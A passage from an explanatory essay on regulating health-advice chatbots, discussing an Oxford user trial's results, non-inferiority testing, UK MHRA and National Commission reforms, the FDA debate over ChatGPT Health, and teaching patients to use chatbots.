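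But most of the 16 months was not spent on testing. About six passed between the end of data collection and the preprint, and another ten before the journal published the article. A regulator or company that kept a test ready, with scenarios and scoring already prepared, would not have to wait for a journal. It could rerun the test for each major version, provided it kept some scenarios private so that new models could not learn them. Someone would still have to decide which changes are large enough to require a new test, and eight weeks is a long time for a company that updates its product every few months.

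Testing before release also comes too late for the chatbots people already use. A strict rule for new health products might push people toward general chatbots that nobody has tested for this purpose. These are good reasons to test existing products as well and publish the results, so that people at least know what they are using.

The most difficult objection is that many people who consult a chatbot would otherwise search the web or get no advice at all. If a chatbot helps them as much as a search does, keeping it off the market does not protect them. A test could require a chatbot to be better than people's usual sources, or it could allow the chatbot to be worse by up to an agreed margin. The second standard, called non-inferiority, is much easier to meet.

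The Oxford chatbots might have met a standard for choosing care that limited how far their users could score below the control group. The trial's margin of error was 5.6 points, so a chatbot whose users scored exactly the same as the control group would pass if the limit were 10 points and fail if it were 5. A trial would need about 1,540 responses per group to have an 80% chance of showing that an equally good chatbot is at most 5 points worse. The Oxford chatbots would have failed on naming conditions under either limit, since their users scored about 13 points lower than the control group.

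So the policy depends heavily on which of the two tasks matters. A health service that wants to direct patients to the right place may not care much whether they can name their illness. Chatbots should also be compared with what their users would otherwise rely on, since not everyone has something like the NHS website. The Express Tribune reports that the researchers plan similar studies in other countries and languages and at later dates. These could show whether chatbots do better where the alternative is worse.

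### Regulators in the UK and the United States

In the UK, whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends on what its developer says it is for. The MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) explains that a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to count if its developer makes no medical claims for it. An LLM developed, adapted or promoted for medical purposes probably does count, and then has to comply with the rules for medical devices.

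Daniel Pye (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* that OpenAI had confirmed in January 2026 that it was keeping ChatGPT Health out of the UK and the EU until it had worked through additional compliance measures. People in Britain could still describe a sudden headache to ordinary ChatGPT. The models in the Oxford trial were also general-purpose, so a rule that applied only to medical devices might not have required anyone to test them.

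The MHRA is reconsidering which software should count as a medical device. In its AI Airlock program, companies try out AI devices under the regulator's supervision. One recommendation from the program's second phase, reported in *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (MHRA, 2026), was to update the guidance on intended purpose and on which software counts as a device. Another was to write guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how it will change a product and check that it still works. A repeatable user test would fit well into such a plan. The company could agree to run it after every change of model and hold back any version that did worse.

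The agency also set up an independent commission, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people over a year and published its recommendations in September 2026. As MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes them, new AI models would start with a provisional authorization and operate under close supervision. They would earn fuller authorization by showing that they are safe and work well in practice. Regulators would then monitor them for as long as they were in use, and members of the public could look up reported incidents.

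Bean and colleagues emphasize testing before release, while the Commission would allow some products into use earlier and monitor them closely. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology group, argues that generative AI can change after deployment, so a single approval is not enough. The two approaches are compatible, because regulators could use a trial with paid volunteers to decide whether to allow a chatbot into monitored use.

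HTN reports that provisional products might go to health care providers that can show they are ready to manage AI. A hospital can supervise a tool its staff use, but it is less clear how supervision would work for someone at home asking a chatbot whether to go to hospital. Nobody oversees that use, although 78 members of the public in workshops for the Commission called human oversight a critical condition for using AI in health care.

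The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). According to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the MHRA has committed to draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026, and in 2027 it will consult on how to decide what counts as a device and how to classify its risk. A full timetable is due by spring 2027. Of these steps, the consultation matters most for chatbots because it could change the criteria that now exclude general-purpose models.

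The MHRA does not mention the Oxford trial in its announcement of the Commission's report or in its summary of the government's response. The head of the Health Research Authority, which looks after patients' interests in research, does not mention it either in the Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). There is some agreement on substance, as 61% of respondents to the Commission's earlier research thought the current requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. But these announcements give no reason to credit the trial with the change in policy.

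The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that the FDA should have to act against ChatGPT Health as an unregulated device, because its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them to care. This is Martin's proposal, not the FDA's position. OpenAI says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment. The disagreement is over whether a company's stated purpose should determine if a product is a medical device when many people will predictably use it for something else. If predictable use were decisive, ordinary ChatGPT would be hard to exempt, because people also ask it about their symptoms.

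### Teaching people to use chatbots

Scott Lucas of ECRI told Science News that both AI models and their users may eventually become sophisticated enough to close the gap that the trial found. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Clive Flashman (2026) cites the trial as a reason to teach the public how to use chatbots. He is chief digital officer of Patient Safety Learning, a UK organization that ran workshops on AI in October 2026. People at the workshops said that patients were asking chatbots about symptoms and using them to prepare for appointments, write complaints and check the treatment they had been given. Flashman accepts that the NHS has no obvious mandate to teach people to use commercial products, but asks whether it should do so anyway, since patients will use them regardless.

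A short lesson could plausibly fix some of what went wrong in the Oxford trial. Someone who knew the questions doctors usually ask about a new symptom would probably have told GPT-4o that the headache was sudden. But better messages alone would probably only help chatbot users do as well as people who search the web, so lessons would also have to cover how to judge an answer, for example by asking the chatbot which condition fits best and what would rule it out. Judging answers is harder to teach to people with no medical training.

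Flashman is also concerned about privacy. He recalls care.data, a program to link patients' records that NHS England closed in 2016 after up to 1.5 million people had registered to opt out. He finds it strange that people now paste diagnoses and medication lists into foreign companies' chatbots without asking where the information goes. Telling a chatbot everything relevant will get people better answers, but advice to protect their privacy will make them say less. A good lesson would have to show them which details are needed for a good answer, such as the timing of a pain, and which can be left out, such as a name or a full medical record.

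Teaching also puts more of the work on patients, who may be ill or frightened, even though a chatbot could ask them questions instead. Researchers could easily test whether teaching helps by repeating the Oxford design with two groups using the same chatbot, giving one group a half-page checklist beforehand, and comparing both with people who search the web.
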